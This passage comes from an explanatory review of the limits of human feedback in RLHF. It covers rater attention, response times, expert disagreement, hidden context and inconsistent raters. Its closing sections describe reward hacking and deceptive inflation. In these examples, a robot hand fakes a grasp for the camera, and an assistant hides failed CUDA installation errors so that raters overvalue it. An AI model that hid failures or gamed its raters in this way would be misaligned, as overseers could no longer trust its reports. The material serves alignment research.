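All of these methods assume that the rater has noticed the difference. For example, one pair of recipes might differ only in the garnish, while in another pair, one recipe gives the wrong oven temperature in its ninth step. Votes may split almost evenly on both pairs, on the first because the garnish hardly matters and on the second because few raters notice the mistake.

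In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing describes both situations with one formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

The left side is the log odds of choosing A. On the right, $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would see after considering everything relevant, and $\beta$ is the attention that the rater gives to this pair. The default, $\eta$, is a pull towards one answer regardless of $\Delta$, for instance because it comes first or has a familiar format. The formula is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people look into a question only as far as the effort seems worthwhile. Xing uses the formula as an approximation and doesn't claim that it follows exactly from the theory.

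Suppose there is no default. The two recipes that differ in garnish might have a reward difference of 0.2 and full attention, $\beta = 1$. The two that differ in oven temperature might have a reward difference of 4 but attention of only 0.05. The log odds are 0.2 in both cases, so the better recipe gets 55% of the votes. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model would give both pairs the same small difference in reward, even though the wrong oven temperature ruins one of the recipes.

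Collecting more votes can help, but the number needed rises steeply as attention falls. Suppose one answer is better by 1 point and the developer wants to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 votes if attention is 1 and more than 320 if attention is 0.1, because the information in each vote shrinks with the square of the attention. If attention is zero, no number of votes is enough. Xing therefore advises developers to be especially suspicious of near-even votes where safety is at stake. Skilful or persuasive writing can also draw raters towards the wrong answer, and this formula would count that pull as a default.

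### Correct majorities with a wrong ranking

Low attention does little harm if it is equally low for every pair. All the differences then shrink by the same factor, and their order stays the same. The trouble starts when attention varies. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and the votes are as follows:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer |
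|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right every time. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on the three pairs gives A a reward of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0, so a policy trained on these rewards would learn to prefer B to A.

The error arises because differences between rewards must add up. If A is 0.4 above B and B is 2 above C, then A should be 2.4 above C, but in the votes it is only 0.4 above. No three rewards can match all three results, so the fitted rewards are a compromise. B gains most from the compromise because it beat C so clearly, which it did only because raters found that comparison easy. In general, rewards can match the log odds exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, with the sign reversed for any comparison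 taken backwards. Here, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

Counting majorities would have given the right order in this example, which might suggest that a better statistical model would solve the problem. But Xing proves that votes alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. The proof is short. Choose any rewards at all, and any level of attention for each pair. Then set each pair's default to whatever is left over:

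$$\eta = \text{observed log odds} - \beta\,\Delta$$

The formula now reproduces the votes exactly. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the log odds are 0.4. With full attention, this could mean that A is better by 0.4 and there is no default, or that B is better by 1 and there is a default of 1.4 in favour of A. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, and more votes of the same kind would not change that.

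If developers can rule out defaults, they can infer that the answer most raters prefer is better, but not how much better it is. A small difference that raters see clearly produces the same votes as a large one that they barely see. To learn more, developers need information from outside the votes. For example, they can show each pair in both orders to measure how much the order matters. It is harder to find out how much attention raters paid.

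### A test on Chatbot Arena

Real votes show some sign of the inconsistency that uneven attention would cause. Xing examined data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. He dropped ties, then dropped pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, and kept only the largest group of models linked by comparisons. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

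He then split the log odds into a part that a single score for each model could explain and a cyclic part that no such scores could, as in the example with A, B and C. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in weighted squares. Chance alone produces some cycles, so he simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these sets and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them. A share as large as 4.2% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

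The misfit is small, so a public ranking of models would lose very little by using a single score for each model. Replacing the vote shares with the best single scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, and perhaps only 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side, with a 6% probability that chance explains it.

The test can't show that inattention caused the cycles. Each result combines many prompts and many voters, so cycles could also appear because one model is better at programming, another is better at poetry, and different pairs of models received different questions. Chatbot Arena also didn't choose at random which models to compare. And a small average misfit doesn't rule out serious errors on particular answers, because raters who always overlook a mistake can cast perfectly consistent votes that are still wrong.

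A close vote on Chatbot Arena may also mean that too few people have voted. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that if people prefer one model 56% of the time, researchers need about 730 votes for a 90% chance of detecting that preference. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, 17.6% had a result between 40% and 60%. A near-even result can therefore reflect similar quality, a difference that voters missed or a shortage of votes, and collecting more votes fixes only the shortage.

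### What the time taken adds

A computer can easily record how long a rater takes to choose between two answers. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close, so the time might show how strong a preference is.

Xing measured how much can be learned from response times, using an experiment by other researchers. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer in angle to a target. The experimenters had set the angles, so the difference between the bars was known. Responses took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

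On average, one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, or about 350 times as much. Even if every response time added new information, it would take at least 29 of them to supply one bit.

The best-known explanation of such response times is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It represents the person's thinking as a needle that starts at zero and jitters at random while drifting towards the better option. The needle drifts faster when the difference in reward is larger. Each option has a boundary, and the person chooses the option whose boundary the needle reaches first. A large difference makes the choice quick and almost always correct, but as the difference shrinks, the jitter matters more and the choice becomes slower and less reliable.

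Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this model to train reward models. If the boundaries are at +1 and −1 and $r$ is the difference in reward between A and B, then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}, \qquad \text{average time}=\frac{\tanh(r)}{r}$$

The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, apart from a factor of 2 in the scale of the rewards. The function tanh is close to $r$ for small differences and levels off at 1 for large ones, which leads to the following values:

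| Reward difference | Votes for the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.10 |

When the difference grows from 5 to 10, the votes hardly change, but the response time halves. Response times are therefore most useful when nearly everyone agrees, because votes then give the least information about the strength of the preference. The formulas also give a simple way to calculate the difference by counting each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then dividing the average choice by the average time.

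With only one vote per pair, Sawarni and colleagues cannot average a pair's response times, so they estimate its typical time from other pairs. They designed a loss that limits the harm from errors in this estimate. They prove that, for linear rewards, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of reward differences, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. Their method also recovered rewards more accurately in tests with images and prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. But they simulated both the choices and the response times in those tests with the drift-diffusion model, so the results show what response times could add if people behaved as the model assumes.

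Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used real response times from 42 people making choices about food. Each option was a pair of snacks, one of which the person would receive at random. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. For people unlike those in the training data, adding response times to 16 earlier choices raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. For people like those in the training data, accuracy rose less, from 67.5% to 71.0%. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model to estimate raters' average reward when they want different things.

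Xing suggests that response times could help to separate close pairs from pairs with a hidden difference, and the formulas support this for raters who hurry. Suppose a rater decides on a tenth of the usual evidence, so that the boundaries are at +0.1 and −0.1. An answer that is better by 1 then gets only 55% of the votes, the same share that a careful rater would give to an answer that is better by 0.1. The hurried rater takes about a hundredth of the time that the careful rater would, so a near-even split with fast responses is a sign of haste.

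But if a careful rater never notices the wrong oven temperature, the mistake affects neither the choice nor the response time, so both look as they would for two equally good recipes. The experiment with tilted bars didn't test whether response times would help in such cases, because participants could always see the relevant difference.

### Where the rater looked

Eye-tracking might help identify overlooked details, since it can show whether a rater ever looked at the ninth step of the recipe. In the experiment with tilted bars, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. That is close to the effect of a one-step difference in quality, 1.14. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so the association doesn't prove that looking changed the choice. A rater may also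 look at a detail without understanding it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, used eye-tracking data to train a reward model for text. They treated attention as strongest where a reader is looking and weaker further away, in line with research on how people recognise letters. Their model predicted preferences more accurately than a baseline model, but this doesn't show whether it learned about mistakes that the reader missed.

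### Time, stated strength and agreement on real text

People judge tilted bars and snacks in a second or two. Comparing two long answers from a language model may take minutes, and much of that is reading time, so a slow vote may only mean that the answers were long or the person reads slowly.

To cope with some of this, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups of similar votes, such as those by the same rater. It ranks the votes in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. Because it uses only the order of the times, it needs no formula linking time to strength of preference. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model while using 61–83% as much data.

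The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between language-model answers by 227 crowdworkers. Four people judged each pair and marked whether their preference was clear or slight, so the researchers could compare three measures of preference strength on the same text: response time, the raters' own statements, and agreement among the four raters.

Response time performed poorly, even though the researchers grouped votes by rater and text length. Using raters' own statements raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, which could easily be chance. Using agreement between raters raised it by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

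Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rating form made the response times less useful. Raters also had to mark the strength of their preference, judge several separate qualities and give reasons, and the recorded time may have included these tasks. A form with a single question might produce more useful times. The raters' statements of preference strength had only two levels, and most rankings could use them only when votes with different levels fell into the same group. The results therefore don't show that either measure is useless for text, but response times, which succeeded in simulations, have not yet done so on ratings of this kind.

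Measuring agreement also takes more work than using a timer, because several people have to judge every pair. It is another way of using the percentage of votes that each answer receives, so it misses the same things. Four raters will probably agree about a spelling mistake as readily as about dangerous advice. If none of them notices the wrong oven temperature, they may split evenly, or all choose the ruined recipe because it has the nicer garnish.

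## Experts who disagree for different reasons

Two experts may each see a large difference between two answers and still choose opposite ones, because they want different things from a good answer. Developers who treat agreement between raters as a sign of a strong preference would wrongly conclude from the split vote that the experts saw little difference.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

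In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreements in a field where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote messages from fictional users with mental health problems, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of the messages.

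Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 answers without knowing which model had written each one. One, here called the child psychiatrist, had four years of clinical experience with children and adolescents. The adult psychiatrist had 13 years. The cultural psychiatrist had eight years with both age groups and paid particular attention to patients' cultures.

The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and boundaries (how clearly the answer explains an AI's limits and when to see a professional). Before scoring, they practised together for 90 minutes with a rubric that described every score on every criterion.

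Even so, the experts agreed poorly. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Scores on the eight criteria ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries.

For each topic, the researchers also calculated the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67.

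| Risk in the answer | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Going along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encouraging avoidance (anxiety) | 0.492 |
| Supporting substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforcing obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforcing distorted body image | 0.469 |
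| Punishing ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.02). But the gap is only 0.137 points, and all ten topics fall between the two examples above.

The intraclass correlation also makes the disagreement look worse than it would be in RLHF. If most answers are about equally good, even small differences between raters make the correlation low. A rater who always scores one point lower than the others also reduces it, but would choose the same answer from any pair. RLHF usually records choices, so that kind of disagreement would disappear. Jafari and colleagues didn't ask the psychiatrists to choose between answers, so their data can't show how often they would have preferred different ones.

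### The psychiatrists' reasons

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist after they had rated the answers. The child psychiatrist first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it could not. The adult psychiatrist cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat. The cultural psychiatrist wanted answers to allow for differences between communities and to be open about what an AI can't know.

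These priorities conflicted most on boundaries. The cultural psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The child psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the cultural psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In the interview, the cultural psychiatrist explained that an answer deserved a high score only if it included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI, not a professional. The child psychiatrist thought it was enough if an answer suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy.

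Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed about values, and that more practice with the rubric would not have resolved this. But the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. It requires a clear statement of the AI's role for a 4, and reserves a 2 for answers that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. Asking separately whether the answer contains a disclaimer and whether it needs one would have shown how much of the dispute was about values.

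The researchers also seem to misread one result when they describe the cultural psychiatrist, who averaged above 4.7 on both harm criteria, as seeing the most harm. The rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so by its wording this psychiatrist saw the least. Considering the answers safe but inadequate is still a coherent view, but it differs from being strict about everything.

### What an average leaves out

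Suppose the child psychiatrist scores an answer 4 for boundaries and the cultural psychiatrist scores it 2. The average is 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive, though neither psychiatrist thought that. Another answer that both score 3 would have the same average. But adding one sentence might satisfy everyone about the first answer, while the second may need rewriting.

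An average also favours whichever approach is most common among the people hired. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. They recommend that experts state their approach before they start rating, and that developers keep the ratings from each approach separate. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. Choosing weights is harder for developers of a general chatbot, because they don't know who the next user will be.

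In RLHF, often only one person judges each pair of responses. The reward model combines different people's standards as it learns from their votes, so there may be no visible average to question.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this process mathematically. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rating but the reward model does not receive. This includes who the rater is, what instructions they followed and what mood they were in. For the psychiatrists, it also included the user they pictured while rating. As the adult psychiatrist told the interviewer, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

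Suppose that raters fall into two groups, and nobody records which group a rater belongs to:

| Raters | Value of answer A | Value of answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 1.0 | B |
| Mean value | 0.60 | 0.94 | |

Answer A wins 60% of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives it a reward about 0.41 higher, and training makes the policy more likely to choose it. But B is worth far more on average, because it is nearly as good as A for the larger group and A is worthless to the smaller one.

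As in the tax example, the votes don't record how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by mean value from such comparisons, even with unlimited votes.

Recording preference strength would show that B is the better single answer. Knowing the groups would help more, because a model that gave A to the first group and B to the second would achieve a mean value of 1.0. The model would also have to predict which group each user belongs to.

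Hidden context is often harmless if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because ordinary preference learning will usually still rank the answers by mean value. The ranking can go wrong when some answers divide people much more than others do. The researchers imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the few who need it.

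### Why reward models follow the Borda count

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher reward to the one most raters prefer. With more, it ranks them by Borda count, the scoring rule from the example of the three strategies. Siththaranjan and colleagues define this count equivalently as an answer's average share of the vote across comparisons with the other answers. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in exactly this order if raters compare every pair equally often, votes are unlimited and the model can give each answer any reward.

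The reason lies in how fitting works. Training raises an answer's reward if the answer wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. Apart from a small correction that keeps rewards from growing too large, this stops when predicted and actual wins match for every answer $a$:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards. The answers with the most wins must therefore have the highest rewards.

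This explains the result in the earlier example of uneven attention, where A beat both B and C but B got the highest reward. A won 60% of the votes in each of its comparisons, while B averaged 64%, with 40% against A and 88% against C.

A third answer can also change the result for the two groups of raters. Suppose everyone values answer C at 0.5. A wins 60% of the votes against each of B and C. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model now correctly prefers B. The comparisons with C provide some evidence that the smaller group strongly dislikes A. But if the larger group instead ranked C between A and B, and the smaller group ranked it last, A would average 80% and B only 40%. The ranking of A and B depends partly on which other answers the developers include.

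Real reward models only approximate the Borda count, because raters compare a small fraction of the possible pairs and the model scores new answers by how similar they are to answers in its training data.

### Learning a range of rewards

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer. The simplest version gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts votes with

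$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%.

In an artificial test, most options had a fixed value between 0 and 0.8. The rest were worth at least 1.6 half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a fact hidden from the model. These divisive options win half their comparisons against poor options and half against good ones. Good options always beat poor ones, so no single reward can explain both results, but a wide spread of rewards can. The method found wide spreads for the divisive options.

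A single 60% result could come from either a mean difference of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 or a mean difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, so detecting the disagreement requires comparisons with several other answers.

The researchers then tried the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer for some pairs and the more harmless one for others, but the reward model had no information about which instruction applied. The researchers calculated the share of variation in reward that came from the answers rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes, 0.77 for the harmlessness votes and only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the missing context.

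A developer can use this information to make a model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined votes preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained another version of their model and scored each answer near the bottom of its range. This reduced the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The new model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts when answers were scored by their average reward, so the improvement came from the pessimistic scoring.

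Knowing that an answer is divisive does not restore the missing information. In the example with two groups, the formula above still assigns A the higher mean when given only the votes between A and B, because A won more than half of them. It also treats the two answers' ranges as independent, so it can't represent that the people who reject A are the ones who like B best.

For the mental health answers, developers might learn from a wide range that psychiatrists disagree about missing reminders, but they would need to ask to find out that the cultural psychiatrist wanted a reminder because an AI can't know how isolated a user is. Pessimistic scoring would also give the harshest critics the most influence, which makes sense for jailbreaks but would favour one clinical approach here.

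### Lasting disagreement and noise

Votes can also split because people answer carelessly or have no opinion. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider three explanations for an even split. There may be two camps with fixed views, each person's choice may vary at random from one occasion to the next, or everyone may consider the answers equal and pick one at random because the form requires a choice. If each vote is anonymous and nobody votes twice, all three produce the same data.

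Asking the same raters the same question again shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. When 60% of votes go to one of two answers, two different raters will disagree 48% of the time. If raters contradict their own earlier votes equally often, none of the disagreement between them is lasting, and if they never contradict themselves, all of it is. An option to abstain then identifies raters who had no preference to begin with.

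The three psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement would remain if they rated the answers again. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

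Ordinary raters can be even more erratic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion. In another 14, people seemed to form an opinion on the spot. One of these people gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Such an opinion is unstable but may still reflect something the rater cares about.

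The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. For requests with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Removing the least consistent raters from that dataset reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of raters also judged requests more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results rather than averaging out. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some raters may look reliable only because they are severe. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

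Consistency is also a weak test of knowledge because raters can pass it with scores that barely show which answers were better. The cultural psychiatrist's long run of 2s for boundaries would probably pass easily. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that two raters may each be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other supportive. Repeating the ratings can't reveal this misunderstanding, so someone has to ask the raters what they meant.

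### When doctors lack the same facts

Other doctors' disagreements look less like a clash of approaches. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. The physicians decided whether answers met particular criteria, and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or was noise.

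Missing information made disagreement much more likely. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was almost as low, 13.4%, where medicine itself had no clear answer. When facts are missing, physicians may fill the gaps differently, just as the adult psychiatrist imagined a different user than a colleague would. Asking the user a follow-up question might then resolve more of the disagreement than having the experts debate.

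The 2.4% measures overall leniency, so it could miss coherent differences in approach. A physician who is strict about referrals and relaxed about tone, for example, could look average. Missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may be chance, which is hard to check because no physician judged the same case twice.

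### How many raters an item needs

A small panel can easily miss an approach. If one psychiatrist in ten uses it, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 73% chance of including nobody who does. For a panel of 20, the chance is 12%.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. Their simulations, based on real ratings of toxicity, safety and similar qualities, tested whether researchers could reliably tell two models apart. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They advise adding items if the aim is only to match the majority's verdict, but say that capturing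 the range of opinion requires more raters per item.

These results are about testing models, and training a reward model may call for a different balance. The simulations also drew every rating independently, as if each came from a new person, whereas real raters judge many items and apply their own standards to all of them. *Forest vs Tree* therefore probably underestimates how many ratings researchers need, since *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the number rises once they account for the behaviour of individual raters. Researchers can make that calculation only if the dataset records which ratings came from the same person, and many public datasets do not.

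## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball

Adding raters doesn't help when they all lack the same fact, as happened in the 2017 project that also produced the backflip. People judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Instead, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that on screen it seemed to be holding the ball.

The raters knew what grasping is, but they had trouble judging depth. From a single angle, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. A more careful rater could have found the wrong oven temperature in the recipe, but here the video left out most of the evidence.

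OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. This worked because the designers had noticed the trick and knew what the raters were missing. OpenAI's account is only a few sentences and an animation, so it doesn't show how often such tricks arise.

### Rewarding what raters believe

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of partial observability. They expect the problem to grow as AI assistants do more of their work out of sight. For example, when ChatGPT consulted web pages to answer a question, users could rate the answer without seeing those pages.

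Let $s$ be everything that happened during an attempt and $o$ the part that the rater observed. The attempt has a true value $G(s)$ by the rater's own standards. The rater can't see $s$, so the theory assumes that they consider what might have happened, give each possibility a probability $B(s \mid o)$, and judge the attempt by its average value:

$$G_{\text{believed}}(o)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

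The rater's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with believed values in place of true ones. But standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgement of what actually happened, so with unlimited comparisons it trains the policy to maximise believed value.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a fake one 0, and a rater who sees the hand over the ball is 90% sure that the hand is grasping it. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same, the rater assigns both an expected value of 0.9. The reward then doesn't favor the real grasp, which is probably harder to learn.

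The rater's confidence may have been reasonable at first, but training can make it wrong by favouring anything that looks like a grasp. Lang and colleagues show that if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the current policy behaves, their estimates of its value would be correct on average. They describe such raters as unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can overestimate some attempts and underestimate others. Let $E^+$ be a policy's average overestimation, counting zero for attempts that the rater doesn't overestimate, and let $E^-$ be its average underestimation. Then

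$$\text{average believed value}-\text{average true value}=E^+-E^-$$

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, such as the truly best one. One is deceptive inflation, in which raters believe the policy has a higher value than the reference policy and also overestimate its value by more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it can apply to the robot hand.

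In overjustification, raters underestimate the policy less, but its true value is lower. The researchers compare this to a PhD student's weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next. A student who describes the work for the full hour leaves the supervisor better informed but wastes the time they could have used for planning.

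Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Under that assumption, if the truly best policy does not have the highest believed value, the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

The proof follows from the equation above. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that RLHF selects raises the believed value and lowers the true value, so the left side increases. The right side can increase only if $E^+$ rises, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ falls, which is overjustification. According to Lang and colleagues, the same problems affect DPO.

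### An installation that fails silently

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The rater sees only a log. A successful installation adds a message to the log, and a failed one adds an error message unless the assistant has suppressed errors.

Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the assistant hides the failure. Half of all attempts succeed.

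If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. If the rater considers these equally likely, the believed value of this log is the average of 1 and −5, which is −2.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Believed value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors because the rater prefers a silent log, valued at −2, to an honest error message, valued at −4. RLHF would stop selecting this policy only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. The rater overestimates the policy by 1.5 points on average and doesn't overestimate the honest policy at all, so this is deceptive inflation.

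But suspicion can also cause harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. In this failure, called overjustification, the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

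In a second example, a lack of output can mean success. After installing Python, the assistant can install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installation prints a message only if it fails, but the assistant can request a long log, which the rater would prefer not to read. Stopping after Python is worth 1, installing NumPy successfully is worth 6 without the log and 5 with it, and a failed installation is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed, so the best policy is to try installing NumPy without the log, which is worth 3 on average.

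If a suspicious rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, RLHF selects the long log, which is worth 2.5. If the rater puts the chance at 90%, they value a silent log at 5.5, and RLHF selects a policy that gets credit for installing NumPy without ever trying to.

Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of simulated raters, and the policies changed behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. The researchers chose the raters' beliefs and values, so these tests confirm the reasoning but don't show how often real raters are misled in this way.

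### When several rewards fit the same votes

If developers knew what raters believed, they could fit a reward function to the votes using the value raters believed each behavior had, rather than its true value. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four settings based on the two examples. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three.

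The suspicious rater in the NumPy example shows how the correction works. This rater values a silent log at 1.5. If a run's value is the sum of rewards for its steps, developers can work out from other runs, which the rater saw in full, that stopping is worth 1. Let $x$ be the value of a quiet success. Since the rater gives it a 10% chance,

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times x=1.5$$

so $x=6$, which is correct.

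The same method can't settle the CUDA example. When CUDA installs successfully, there are no errors, so the log looks the same whether or not the assistant chose to suppress them. A successful install is worth 11 in both cases. But if the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the votes would be the same if success were worth 21 with error suppression and 1 without it. A policy trained on those values would suppress errors.

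More votes would only give a more precise estimate of the average. In general, two sets of values $G$ and $G'$ fit the votes equally well if

$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,\bigl[G'(s)-G(s)\bigr]$$

is the same for every observation $o$. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It explains the one setting in which the corrected method failed. In another of their examples, some of the values that fit the votes lead to a policy even worse than the one ordinary RLHF would select.

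Developers can reduce the ambiguity by using evidence other than the votes, or by assuming that an instruction with no visible effect is unlikely to be worth 20 points. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many judgements based on partial observations with a few based on full observations, which are more expensive to collect.

### Modelling beliefs with features

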